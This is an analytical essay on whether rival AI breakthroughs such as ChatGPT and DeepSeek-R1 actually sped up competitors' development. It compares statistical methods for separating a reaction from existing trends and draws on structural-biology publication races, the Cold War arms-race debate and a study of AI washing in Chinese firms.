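# Measuring whether rival breakthroughs actually accelerated AI development

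## The claim and the two episodes: ChatGPT and DeepSeek-R1

The companies that build the most capable AI models compete for users, investors and researchers. A rival breakthrough is a release by one of these companies that the others take as a sign that they have fallen behind. A common view is that such a release makes the others develop AI faster. Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world*, an article for the third anniversary of OpenAI's chatbot, makes the usual claim that the release "accidentally started an arms race" and that Google, Microsoft and the big Chinese technology companies all rushed to respond.

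OpenAI planned for this possibility before launching GPT-4, the large model that followed ChatGPT. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an "acceleration risk", the danger that racing between developers could lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring powerful AI sooner. OpenAI gave this as one reason for spending six months on safety work before the launch, and it recruited forecasters to predict what would increase or reduce the risk. They expected that delaying the launch another six months would reduce acceleration, as would a quieter launch than that of GPT-3, an earlier model. OpenAI called its forecasting approach experimental and added that keeping quiet helps less when the public can easily try a new capability. These were predictions, so they don't show whether the acceleration OpenAI feared occurred.

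Many policy arguments depend on whether releases push rivals to develop AI faster. If they do, a company that holds a model back slows the whole field a little, and a government that speeds up to stay ahead partly defeats its own purpose, because its rivals speed up in response. If chip supply and existing plans have instead already fixed the pace at which rivals build, a developer that holds back loses market share and gives the world little extra time, while a leader who promises to speed up in response to a competitor may be unable to do so this year.

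### Words, reallocation and acceleration

The word "racing" can refer to three different things. The first is talk, such as an executive or a minister saying that we must hurry. The second is reallocation, a change in where money, computing power, staff or time goes. The third is acceleration, when AI capabilities or products arrive earlier than they would have without the rival's breakthrough.

None of these guarantees the next. Suppose a developer plans to release a model in September, and a rival releases a better one in March. If the chief executive tells the staff that the company's survival is at stake but everyone goes back to work as before, the company has only talked, and the model still comes out in September. If the chief executive also moves forty engineers onto the project, setting back their previous work, but the project is waiting for a data center that opens in July, the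 company has reallocated staff and the model still comes out in September. Acceleration can also happen without talk or reallocation. A researcher might read the rival's published paper and borrow a training method from it, so that the model is ready in August.

People can easily mistake reallocation for acceleration because the project that gains resources is usually the one in the news. In December 2025, after Google released its Gemini 3 model, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told staff that he was putting more resources into improving ChatGPT. According to Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, he also said that OpenAI would delay other work, including its advertising plans. Within a fixed budget, speeding up one project slows others. Delaying advertising probably has little effect on AI capability, but taking the same people from long-term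 research could improve the chatbot that winter and delay its successor.

Acceleration also varies in size. The smallest kind is a pull-forward, in which a company does something it had already planned, but sooner. If a finished model goes on sale two weeks early and the next one arrives on its original date, the public gains two weeks only once. People who fear a race, or want to win one, usually have in mind something much bigger, where every later model also comes sooner. Measuring either effect requires a comparison with a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the breakthrough, which nobody can observe.

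### From chip order to release

How much a company can speed up depends on how far along it is in developing a frontier model, one at the leading edge of capability. The steps run roughly in this order, though they overlap and a developer usually has several models at different stages.

| Step | What happens | What a worried company can change within weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering chips | The developer, or a cloud company that rents to it, buys specialized processors, most often from Nvidia | It can place a larger order, but the chips come when the factory and the queue allow |
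| Building the data center | Contractors put up the building and connect power, cooling and networks; technicians install the chips | Very little, unless someone else has working capacity to rent |
| Training | The model learns from a huge body of text, and then from narrower exercises | Which project gets the chips already running, and what further training an existing model receives |
| Testing | Staff and outside experts look for errors and dangerous abilities, and the developer tries to fix them | How long testing lasts, at the price of knowing less about the model |
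| Release | The developer opens the model to customers or the public | The date, the price, the publicity and who gets access |

The rows list the slow steps first. A product released a month after a rival's cannot have used chips ordered in response, so the quickest reactions have to come from the lower rows. Chips also take time to install after delivery. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes that one or two quarters pass between the sale of a chip and its first useful work, partly because the cloud company CoreWeave reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025, though this had fallen to weeks by late that year.

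A single company may be able to get around all this by renting chips, but if those chips come from another developer's cluster, the industry's total computing power doesn't increase.

Training is harder to classify because its two stages differ greatly in length. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. Nvidia's announcement of September 2022 said that training large language models "sometimes" took months (insideHPC, *NVIDIA Hopper in Full Production*, 2022). In fine-tuning, developers then train the same model further towards something they want, for instance by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. Fine-tuning normally needs far less computing power, but it can change a model a great deal. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) describes how DeepSeek, a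 Chinese AI company, trained its existing V3 model by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. A company that already has a strong pre-trained model can therefore answer a rival much sooner than one that has to begin with pre-training. ChatGPT and DeepSeek-R1 were both made by fine-tuning existing models.

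### ChatGPT, November 30, 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a free "research preview". According to the launch post (OpenAI, 2022), the company fine-tuned the chatbot from a GPT-3.5 series model that had finished training early that year. It used the same methods as for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model for following instructions, with small differences in how it collected the data. The release mainly gave the public a new way to use the technology, through conversations that anyone could try.

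OpenAI's staff underestimated the reaction to ChatGPT. According to an account quoted by the software developer Willison (2023), some employees ran a betting pool on the number of users in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president said ChatGPT reached a million users within five days. About three weeks after the launch, Google's alarm was public. Business Insider's *Google's management has reportedly issued a 'code red'* (2022), following the New York Times, reported that chief executive Sundar Pichai was moving some teams onto AI products.

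GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT appeared. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test it that same month, and more than fifty took part before its release in March 2023. Without ChatGPT, Google would therefore probably still have faced an OpenAI model considerably stronger than the one that launched with ChatGPT, only a few months later. It is hard to say whether GPT-4 would have caused as much alarm on its own, since the public came to use it mainly through ChatGPT. But a fair estimate of ChatGPT's effect would compare it with a later, perhaps smaller shock rather than with no shock at all.

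The other was the H100, Nvidia's new processor for AI. Smith (2022), in *NVIDIA*, reported on September 20, 2022, that the chip, first shown in March, was in full production and somewhat late. The first systems were due in October. Customers who ordered Nvidia's own flagship H100 machines that day could expect them in four to seven months, and the large cloud companies planned to offer H100s from 2023. Epoch AI credits ChatGPT with setting off the boom in AI investment, and notes that Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023. ChatGPT may well explain much of the demand, but the new chips were already in production before its release, and some of those sales would have happened anyway.

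The same caution applies to Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI, which Quartz lists among the consequences of the launch. OpenAI was already working closely with Microsoft and had trained both GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT on Microsoft's Azure computers.

According to Goldman, Pichai said in 2025 that Google would probably have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line" even without ChatGPT, and that its version still had many problems when ChatGPT came out. If he is right, ChatGPT's release only brought Google's chatbot forward by months. But he was speaking with three years' hindsight, and as the head of Google he has an obvious interest in saying it was only a few months behind.

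### DeepSeek-R1, January 20, 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek (2025) claimed that R1 performed on a par with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. Anyone could download R1 and build on it, including for profit. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one) for using R1 through its own service.

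The greatest alarm came a week later, on Monday, January 27, when Nvidia's shares fell 17%, a loss of roughly $600 billion in market value (McKenna, 2025, *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*). President Trump said that the release "should be a wake-up call for our industries" (InvestmentNews, *Nvidia stock slumps 17% amid DeepSeek shock, but rival shows cracks*). The shock came partly from the claim that DeepSeek had trained its model for under $6 million. Mercer and colleagues trace that figure to V3, the base model, which DeepSeek had published in late December, about a month before the markets reacted.

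The technique was not new to the Americans either. OpenAI had released o1-preview on September 12, 2024, four months before R1, and said then that the next update was in development (OpenAI, 2024). OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), published the same day, attributed the model's skill to large-scale reinforcement learning. DeepSeek then put a limited preview of R1 on the web and promised to release the model openly. *Reasoning Revealed*, a report on that preview, found it comparable to o1-preview on several mathematics and problem-solving tests. On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, and the smaller o3-mini. Willison's live notes record that outside safety testing of o3-mini was starting then, a month before R1 came out.

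Other Chinese companies released models around the same time as R1. Mercer and colleagues list a reasoning model from iFlytek on January 15, one from Moonshot AI on the same day as R1, and a new model from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, on January 22. They suggest that Chinese developers may have wanted to release their work before the Lunar New Year holiday. These other releases make it harder to attribute a change in American behavior that winter to R1 alone.

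Spending plans were also under way before R1. OpenAI and its partners announced the Stargate Project, a $500 billion plan for AI data centers, on January 21, one day after R1 and six days before the sell-off. A plan of that size takes more than a day to put together. Several of the largest technology companies also report their results in late January and tell investors what they expect to spend, so a bigger 2025 budget announced after R1 may have been settled before it.

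R1 offers a possible case of acceleration through learning rather than racing. DeepSeek published its method along with the model. On January 25, five days after the release, researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology described an attempt to reproduce the approach on a much smaller model, with only 8,000 training examples. Mercer and colleagues report that the smaller model's score on the AIME doubled, from 16.7% to 33.3%. Some of the work may have been under way before the release, since five days is so short. Still, a published method can save others months of work, whether or not they feel threatened.

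In OpenAI's public reply, late on January 27, US time, Altman called R1 impressive and wrote "we will pull up some releases". He also said in the post that OpenAI was mostly excited to continue with its research roadmap, according to Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* (2025). Taken at face value, this meant OpenAI would release some products earlier without changing its overall plan. Writing in early February, Mercer and colleagues thought it too early to tell whether DeepSeek had made OpenAI rush. They nevertheless described o3-mini, released on January 31, as a response to DeepSeek, although Quartz had reported when it was announced in December that OpenAI planned to launch it around the end of January.

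## How to separate a rival's effect from the existing trend

Whether o3-mini was a response to DeepSeek's R1 depends on when OpenAI would have released it anyway. Nobody can observe that, so an analyst has to use an observable substitute, such as the company's own past, other companies, or a plan written before R1 came out. Each choice leads to a different research design and rests on an assumption that may be false.

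### A company that was growing anyway

Suppose a company spends $100 million on AI equipment in one quarter and raises its spending by 10% every quarter after that. A rival announces a breakthrough just after the end of quarter 4. The table shows the company's spending, in millions of dollars, if it ignores the rival and if it starts ordering 20% more equipment than it otherwise would have. In the second case, the company pays for each order three quarters later, so an order from quarter 5 appears in the accounts in quarter 8.

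| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the rival | 100 | 110 | 121 | 133 | 146 | 161 | 177 | 195 |
| Orders 20% more | 100 | 110 | 121 | 133 | 146 | 161 | 177 | 234 |

The simplest design is a before-and-after comparison, which assumes spending would have stayed flat without the breakthrough. The company spends $464 million in the first four quarters. If it ignores the rival, it spends $679 million in the next four, and attributing that 46% rise to the breakthrough would be wrong. If it reacts, it spends $718 million, a rise of 55%. The reaction adds only about 6% to the year's total, and the rest of the increase would have happened anyway.

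The delay can also hide a real reaction. This company responded immediately and by a lot, but its accounts look normal in quarters 5, 6 and 7.

### Comparing with the old trend

An interrupted time series allows for growth. The analyst works out the path that spending was following before the event, extends it, and treats any gap between that path and actual spending as the effect. This assumes that the old growth rate would have continued and that nothing else disturbed it. A common way to do it is to fit one equation to the whole series:

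ln(Sₜ) = a + b·t + c·Dₜ + eₜ

Here Sₜ is spending in quarter t, a sets the starting level, b is the growth rate, and eₜ is the part the equation doesn't explain. Dₜ is 0 before the reaction shows up and 1 from then on, so c measures the jump. The equation uses logarithms because they turn steady percentage growth into a straight line.

If the analyst knows about the payment delay and sets D to 1 from quarter 8, the equation correctly gives a c of 0.18, which corresponds to a 20% increase. An analyst who expects an immediate reaction would set D to 1 from quarter 5. With the same eight figures, c is then about −0.06, as if the breakthrough had reduced spending by 6%. This happens because the late jump makes the fitted growth rate too steep, so spending in quarters 5 to 7 falls below the trend that rate implies.

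The estimate also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. Suppose the company ignores the rival, and the analyst draws a straight line through the first four dollar figures and extends it. Because spending compounds, it exceeds the line by $39 million in total over the next four quarters. The analyst would find a false effect almost exactly the size of the real reaction. Small errors in the growth rate can also create a false effect. If quarterly growth had risen from 10% to 12% after quarter 4 for some unrelated reason, the year's total would have been nearly 5% higher. Real spending is much more erratic than in this example, and a year of history isn't enough to rule out a change of that size.

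An event study avoids much of this by looking at a period so short that the trend hardly matters. In finance, analysts work out how a company's shares normally move with the market and subtract that from what happened:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

The share's usual drift is α and its usual sensitivity to the market is β. If α is about zero and β is 1.5, a share that falls 5% on a day when the market falls 2% has an abnormal return of −2%. The method assumes that investors learned of the event during the chosen days and received no other important news about the company. R1 fits these assumptions badly because the largest fall in share prices came a week after the release. A share price also reflects only what investors think a company will earn, and they may expect a spending race that never happens.

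### Comparing with other companies or with a plan

Difference-in-differences uses companies that the event didn't affect as a stand-in for the missing counterfactual:

effect = (change in affected companies) − (change in unaffected companies)

The comparison assumes that both groups would have changed by the same proportion without the event. In the example, spending by the company that reacts grows by a factor of 1.76 between quarters 4 and 8. If spending by a similar company that never felt threatened grew by a factor of 1.46, dividing the first factor by the second gives 1.20, the true 20% effect. (For percentage growth, it is best to subtract logarithms, which is equivalent to dividing.) But if the breakthrough also led the comparison company to spend 10% more than it otherwise would have, the same calculation gives only 9%.

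The last design compares a plan from before the event with what followed. Suppose that after quarter 4, but before the rival's announcement, the company told investors it would spend $680 million over the next year. It then spent $718 million, nearly 6% more. Unlike a trend line, the plan already includes things outsiders can't see, such as a new data center or a model due in the autumn. For release dates, a plan may be the only baseline. OpenAI's announcement in December 2024 that it meant to launch o3-mini around the end of January is much better evidence than any average gap between its earlier models.

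This design assumes that the plan was a fair forecast. Companies often have reasons to promise too little spending or too early a launch, so the analyst also needs to know how far they usually miss. If the invented company normally spends 4% more than it says it will, less than 2% is left to attribute to the rival. The company also has to have made the plan before it heard about the rival's model. Otherwise, the plan may already include its reaction, and comparing the plan with what followed would show no effect.

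### Why two breakthroughs are so few

All these methods work best with many events and many companies, but there are only two main events here, and only a handful of companies develop frontier models or pay for the data centers. If a breakthrough directly threatens one of five companies, there is a one-in-five chance that this company will change its spending more than the other four even if the breakthrough has no effect. Collecting more quarters of data helps less than it seems to, because the companies buy from the same chip suppliers and respond to the same economy, so their figures tend to rise and fall together.

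An analyst can test a method by applying it to quarters without a major release. If it produces "effects" as large as ChatGPT's in several of them, its estimate for ChatGPT is not reliable. In AI, however, important releases come so often that such quarters are hard to find.

There is also no clearly unaffected company to use as a comparison. Every large AI developer knew about ChatGPT within days, as did their investors and suppliers. An airline may have ignored it, but there is no reason to think its spending would otherwise have grown like Google's. Comparing AI companies with each other can also mislead when chips are scarce. If a company alarmed by a rival outbids a less alarmed one for chips, its spending rises and the other's falls. Difference-in-differences then counts the same chips twice and shows a large effect even though the industry's total hasn't changed.

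Product cycles are another obstacle. GPT-4 was already in testing when ChatGPT came out, and cloud companies were already due to start offering Nvidia's new H100 chips in 2023. Any comparison of 2022 with 2023 mixes these planned launches with the reaction to ChatGPT. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because both affected every company at the same time. An analyst needs records of orders and plans to subtract what was already coming.

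The analyst also has to choose a date for the rival's breakthrough. For DeepSeek, the candidates include the preview of R1 in late 2024, the release of V3 in December, the release of R1 on January 20 and the market fall on January 27. An analyst who tries all four and reports the one with the biggest change will usually find an apparent effect. It is safer to pick the date before looking at the results, for a reason unrelated to them. The right date may also differ by company. Engineers who follow Chinese research probably knew about DeepSeek's progress weeks before their chief executives had to answer questions about it.

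Anticipation makes a rival's effect harder to separate from the existing trend. DeepSeek had promised to release R1 openly, so a competitor that took the preview seriously could have begun reacting in December. Its spending or hiring would then already be rising when the "before" period ended. A before-and-after comparison would miss part of the reaction, and a trend line fitted to that period would project the early reaction forward as if it were normal growth.

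### Demand or fear of a rival

Even a perfect estimate of how much ChatGPT raised spending would not explain why spending rose. Google learned from ChatGPT both that OpenAI had the better product and that many people wanted to use a chatbot. A company that cared only about customers would respond by buying chips, hiring engineers and releasing its own chatbot quickly, but so would a company that cared only about not losing to OpenAI. Because both reasons appeared on the same day, no method that relies on timing can separate them.

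Whether a company sped up out of fear of a rival or to meet customer demand doesn't always matter. To estimate what would have happened if OpenAI had kept ChatGPT to itself, we can count the customers ChatGPT attracted as part of its effect and subtract only the demand that was already growing. But the reason matters a great deal for predicting the next episode. A company driven by fear would react to an impressive rival model that hardly anyone uses, while a company driven by demand would mostly ignore it. An agreement between competitors to slow down might reassure the fearful company, but it would do little to satisfy customers waiting for service.

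How a company uses its computing power is perhaps the most useful clue. More customers create an immediate need for computing power to run existing models, while a rival's better model creates a need to train a new one. If most of the additional computing power goes into training while customer numbers are flat, fear of the rival more likely explains the increase than demand does. This isn't conclusive, since a company may also train a better model because its customers are asking for one.

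Contracts and prices also help distinguish building to meet demand from building in response to a rival. If a company is meeting demand, its existing machines should be busy, its customers should be signing long contracts, and it shouldn't need to cut prices. A company that builds without likely customers, or gives its product away to keep users, seems more worried about a rival. But data centers take so long to build that even a sensible company that isn't worried about rivals has to start before its customers arrive.

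One could also compare companies that differ in how much a rival's breakthrough threatens them. A cloud company that rents out chips but doesn't develop its own models gains from a boom in chatbots and loses little if one chatbot beats another. If such companies raised their spending as much as the model developers did, demand would seem enough to explain the increase. But the developers are among their customers, and when a developer rents more chips in response to a rival's breakthrough, the cloud company's accounts record that as demand.

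The best test would be an event that gives a company less reason to build for demand but more reason to build out of fear, such as a rival taking its customers. R1 comes closer to this than ChatGPT, since it was free to download and cheap to use, and American developers could expect to lose some business to it. But cheaper AI may also increase total use, so a company might reasonably keep building without fearing a rival. Budget documents from before and after the release that give the reasons for spending would settle much of this, but companies rarely publish them.

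### Biologists in a race to publish

In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), economists Hill and Stein separate the effect of competition from that of the work's importance in one field, structural biology. Researchers in this field work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and compete to publish first. Second-place projects are nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top journal and receive 21% fewer citations, according to Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science*.

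Hill and Stein begin with a model of two scientists working on the same protein, neither of whom can see how far the other has got. Each decides how long to work before publishing. If that time is m, the project is worth

e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [π·θ₁ + (1 − π)·θ₂]

P is the project's potential, the credit a perfect result would bring, and Q(m) is the quality of the work, which rises with time but by less and less. π is the chance of finishing first, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the winner's and runner-up's shares of the credit. The term e^(−rm) discounts credit that comes later. Working longer improves Q but lowers π, so a scientist who thinks a competitor is likely will stop sooner. Since important proteins attract more competitors, the model predicts that researchers will rush the most important ones and do their lowest-quality work on them.

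The Protein Data Bank, an international archive, provides unusually good data for testing this. It records when a team collected its X-ray data and when it deposited the finished structure, and it scores how well each structure fits the experimental evidence. To avoid judging importance with hindsight, Hill and Stein predicted each protein's citations from what researchers could have known beforehand, such as the organism it comes from and the number of earlier papers about it. Using about 16,000 structures from university and industry laboratories, they compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. The high-potential proteins were over 60% more likely to be the subject of a race between two teams. Researchers finished them about two and a half months sooner than low-potential proteins, which typically took 1.8 years, and the quality of the structures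 was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Important proteins might be harder to solve, which would explain the lower quality without any racing. Allowing for each protein's size and complexity reduced the quality gap by only about 10%. The more convincing check uses federally funded groups whose job was to solve a wide variety of structures for general use. They published papers on only 19% of their structures, against 83% for the other laboratories, and had much less reason to care about being first. A difficult protein should be difficult for everyone, so Hill and Stein compared how the two kinds of laboratory changed as a protein's potential rose. The other laboratories sped up, while the federally funded groups, if anything, took slightly longer, and the quality of their structures fell less steeply.

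Comparing the two groups' averages would have been misleading. The federally funded groups were faster at every level of potential, by more than a year on average, probably in part because they often didn't write a paper at all. Comparing the slopes removes that difference. This is the same logic as difference-in-differences, with potential in place of time.

The evidence on speed is weaker than the evidence on quality. When Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same senior scientist, the quality gap mostly remained, but the difference in speed shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Their dates also leave out the time spent growing protein crystals, which can be the slowest step. A survey experiment gives the argument some support, since researchers who were led to believe that a project was very competitive worked faster and did fewer quality checks.

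Some of the time saved was used up later, when other teams improved many of the rushed structures and recovered most of the lost quality, usually by running an entirely new experiment. An AI company that launches a model early and then spends months repairing it may likewise lose some of the time it saved, and the release date alone wouldn't show this.

The study makes it plausible that competition speeds up technical work and lowers its quality. It can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in AI, and the method would be hard to copy there, because no publicly funded group builds frontier models at the same scale without caring who is first. The nearest substitute is comparing teams within one AI company, but a threatened team may gain engineers from an unthreatened one, which exaggerates the difference between them.

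### The nuclear arms race that may not have been one

During the Cold War, many American experts believed that the United States and the Soviet Union were driving each other to build ever more nuclear weapons. They thought American planners always overestimated what the Soviets would build and then built too much in response, which gave the Soviets a reason to do the same. The nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter disagreed and checked these claims against records.

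In *Is There A Strategic Arms Race?*, Wohlstetter (1974) tested the claim that Americans always overestimated future Soviet missile and bomber numbers. He compared 51 predictions that US defense secretaries made between 1962 and 1971 with what the Soviets had actually deployed by the predicted dates. The midpoint of the predicted range was too high in only two of the 51 cases, and even the top of the range was too high in only nine.

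The errors were larger than they first appeared, because a forecast of the total number of Soviet missiles looks fairly accurate if most of them already exist. For long-range land-based missiles, the midpoint forecasts averaged 67% of the actual total. When Wohlstetter counted only the missiles the Soviets had not yet started building, the forecasts averaged 33% of the actual number. AI forecasts need the same check, since a prediction of all the chips a company will own in two years can seem good while badly missing the number it will buy.

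His figures also show how comparing plans with results can mislead. American forecasters had been guessing too low for a decade, so someone who took their forecasts as the Soviets' original plan would have seen an enormous overshoot and might have blamed it on an American provocation. Similarly, if analysts regularly underestimate AI spending, spending above their forecasts in the year after ChatGPT is weak evidence of a reaction.

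In the second article, *Rivals, But No "Race"*, Wohlstetter (1974) argued that a side that is racing must at least be increasing its forces and budgets quickly, and that the United States was not. In constant 1974 dollars, US spending on strategic forces fell from over $19 billion in the peak years of 1956 to 1961 to $6.77 billion in 1974. He thought arms race theorists had assumed a race and then looked for a mechanism, when they should have started with what the two sides did.

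Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone, whose reply appeared beside the second article, objected that Wohlstetter had counted missiles, which the Americans had underestimated, and ignored the accuracy of Soviet missiles and the number of warheads on each, which they had overestimated. The choice of measure does affect the result. By Wohlstetter's own figures, the number of American offensive warheads rose by about half between the late 1950s and 1972, while their average explosive power fell by more than three quarters. In AI, too, the number of new models, the money spent and the chips installed could show different trends, so analysts should choose among them before seeing which one fits their hypothesis.

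Falling budgets also don't prove that the two countries ignored each other, because American spending might have fallen faster without the Soviet buildup. Wohlstetter shows that the United States wasn't racing in the ordinary sense, but not that it didn't react. Paul Nitze, in another reply, described a case where both sides reacted. The Americans expected large Soviet missile defenses and put several warheads on each missile to get past them. The Soviets then canceled defenses that the new warheads would have defeated.

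Wohlstetter himself had similarly pointed out that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara decided against building a large missile defense because the growth of Soviet forces made it look futile. An AI company might likewise respond to a rival's breakthrough by abandoning a product that now seems hopeless. Looking only for increases in spending will miss that kind of reaction.

Neither side of this argument was neutral. Warnke (2019), in *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy*, writes that Wohlstetter also wanted to undermine a recent arms control treaty with the Soviets. The author's grandfather, Paul C. Warnke, a former defense official who favored arms control, wrote the best-known reply. He didn't dispute the figures, but he thought seeking an advantage in nuclear weapons was pointless and described the two countries as "jogging in tandem on a treadmill to nowhere."

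AI spending has been rising very fast, so it passes the test that American nuclear spending failed. This makes it possible that the companies are racing but doesn't show that they are, because their spending would also rise every year if each were only trying to meet growing demand from its own customers.

### What would count as reallocation

Evidence of reallocation has to show a shift in resources that wasn't going to happen anyway.

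- A statement from a company would have to name the project that gains resources and the work that loses them, and later records would have to agree. A change in share prices can't show reallocation, because investors make it and the company doesn't.
- An early release would have to beat a date that the company set before the breakthrough, and there would have to be signs that people or computing power moved to make it possible. Launching a finished model early is only a pull-forward.
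- Safety testing would have to be shorter than for earlier models of similar ability and risk, without better tools or a simpler model to explain it.
- Capital expenditure would have to exceed the guidance from before the breakthrough by more than the company's usual error, and late enough for the company to have received and paid for new orders.
- Chip orders and building contracts would have to date from after the breakthrough and go beyond existing plans. To show that the whole industry built more, total capacity would have to rise too, since one company can simply take another's place in the queue.
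- Hiring would have to exceed earlier plans, or named teams would have to lose people to the project that competes with the rival. A new name for a department isn't enough.
- Faster progress in AI capabilities can't show reallocation by itself, because it measures results. It could support a claim of acceleration if records of spending, staff or computing power had changed first, and by enough to explain it.

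## Company statements and share prices

Statements and share prices usually change first after a rival breakthrough. They can change within days, long before a company could install new chips or train a new model. But executives and ministers usually want something from their audience, and investors trade on the profits they expect.

### Google's "code red"

In December 2022, Google's management declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. Citing an internal memo and audio recording, Grant and Metz reported in the New York Times that Pichai had upended the work of numerous groups. Google had reassigned teams from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to develop and release AI products, until a conference expected in May.

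The managers were talking to their own staff, which makes their alarm more believable than a public remark. They may still have exaggerated, since it is easier to take people off other projects in an emergency. But Google had a lot to lose, since search had brought in $149 billion the year before, more than half its revenue, according to Axios' *How ChatGPT could disrupt the business of search* (2022). If a chatbot answers a question in a few sentences, people have less reason to click on an advertisement.

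This account partly meets the test for reallocation. It names the departments that gave up staff and the work those staff moved to, but not how many people moved or which projects lost them. Google already had a chatbot, LaMDA, that Grant and Metz thought could rival ChatGPT. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, described the code red as an order to add generative AI within months to every major Google service with more than a billion users. That would bring existing technology to more people sooner, but wouldn't necessarily improve Google's next model.

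Google sounded much calmer in public. Pichai gave his first long interview after the launch to a New York Times podcast in 2023. "Did I issue a code red? No," he said, as quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Talks Bard & The Future Of Search*. He conceded that other people had probably sent emails using the phrase and confirmed that he was asking teams to move urgently. He denied only that he had given the order himself, which does not contradict the reported reassignments.

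Pichai had good reasons to sound calm. Google had just released its own chatbot, Bard, to a muted reception, and visible panic from its chief executive would have made the company look further behind. That June, Fortune (2023) judged that his latest comments seemed designed to show that Google wasn't panicking. He later said he had been "excited" by ChatGPT's launch because he "knew the window had shifted" (City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*). Anyone relying only on these public remarks would probably underestimate how much Google changed that winter.

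### Promises and warnings after DeepSeek-R1

Altman wrote his post about R1 on the day Nvidia's shares fell. His readers included investors who were suddenly unsure how much computing power AI needed. OpenAI and its partners had just announced Stargate, so he needed people to keep believing that better AI takes more chips. He wrote in the post that computing power was "more important now than ever before," as Business Standard reported.

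Altman's post promising to "pull up some releases" committed OpenAI to little, because it named no product, date or team, and o3-mini was already due within days. The post is evidence that he wanted OpenAI to look quick and confident. Checking whether OpenAI brought any releases forward would require comparing their dates with its earlier schedule.

The memo that Altman sent to staff in December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, is better evidence because it named work that OpenAI would delay. But according to Goldman's account in Fortune (2025), Altman also promised a new reasoning model the following week and claimed that it beat Gemini 3 in internal tests. OpenAI must have built most of that model before he wrote the memo. At the time, the company was counting on raising another $100 billion, and dozens of its top researchers had left for competitors, so Altman had reason to make his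 staff feel both that they were in danger and that they could win. He must also have known that the memo could leak.

Governments have even less to lose by sounding alarmed. When President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call for our industries", he was asking companies to compete harder and committed his government to nothing. A president can use a foreign success to argue for policies he already wanted. Evidence that the government reacted would have to be a new budget, rule or contract that officials weren't already preparing.

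Public attention to a breakthrough also fades long before companies could finish any data center or research project they started in response. Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026), in *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, tracked posts by selected Bluesky communities. Mentions of DeepSeek peaked when R1 came out and then fell to a low, flat level. These were mostly ordinary users, including artists and academics, so their posts are weak evidence of what AI companies did.

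### AI washing in Chinese companies

AI washing means exaggerating a company's work on AI, usually to impress investors. Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, measured it in about 2,300 companies listed on mainland Chinese stock exchanges, using data from 2018 to mid-2025. Because they measured talk and investment separately, they could check whether both rose after ChatGPT's release.

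To measure talk, they searched company reports and investor presentations for 142 AI-related terms, giving more weight to terms that stood out in a particular document. They then had Qwen-VL, an AI model that can read images, compare the charts with the text around them. A chart with real technical detail that matched the text scored near 0 for exaggeration. A generic picture next to inflated claims scored near 1. The final score was

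talk = weighted frequency of AI terms × (1 + exaggeration)

so the most exaggerated presentation counts twice as much as a sober one with the same words. To check the model's judgment, Wen and Guo had people score 500 documents without seeing its answers, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.81.

Their investment index combines the share of a company's new patents for inventions rather than minor designs, its new software and data assets relative to revenue, and the share of its pay that goes to technical research staff. They rescaled both indices every quarter to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

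Companies that talked more about AI than others also tended to invest more. But when a company began to talk about AI more than it usually did, its investment didn't rise over the next four quarters. The second comparison is the relevant one for a company that has just announced it must move faster. Companies that had trouble raising money invested slightly less after talking more.

For the ChatGPT test, Wen and Guo used difference-in-differences. They compared companies that had been in the top 30% of their industry for talk and the bottom half for investment before 2022 with the other companies in the same industries. The two groups' trends did not differ significantly before ChatGPT. Afterwards, relative to the others, the first group's talk rose by 0.385 standard deviations and its investment fell by 0.215. If the scores followed a bell curve, changes of that size would move a company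 from the 50th percentile to about the 65th for talk and about the 41st for investment.

Because the indices are rescaled every quarter, they can't show whether these companies' investment fell in absolute terms. If the companies raised their investment by 10% while everyone else raised theirs by 30%, their score would still drop. Wen and Guo also selected these companies because they already talked a lot and invested little. One would normally expect such extreme companies to move back towards the average, talking less and investing more. They did the opposite, which makes the finding more convincing.

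The investment index is the weaker of the two measures. Examiners can take years to grant an invention patent, so a company that began serious research the day after ChatGPT came out might have had few patents granted by 2025. The index also leaves out spending on servers and chips, and its pay figure covers all technical research staff, whether or not they work on AI. Wen and Guo conclude that the companies deliberately exaggerated, but some of them may have been spending on things the index doesn't count.

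The companies had a motive to exaggerate. A talk score one standard deviation higher was associated with a share price gain of about 1.3% in the days around an earnings announcement. After 180 days, talk alone no longer made a clear difference, and companies that had talked a lot but invested little did much worse. Many of those companies had also been unusually enthusiastic about blockchain and the metaverse a few years earlier.

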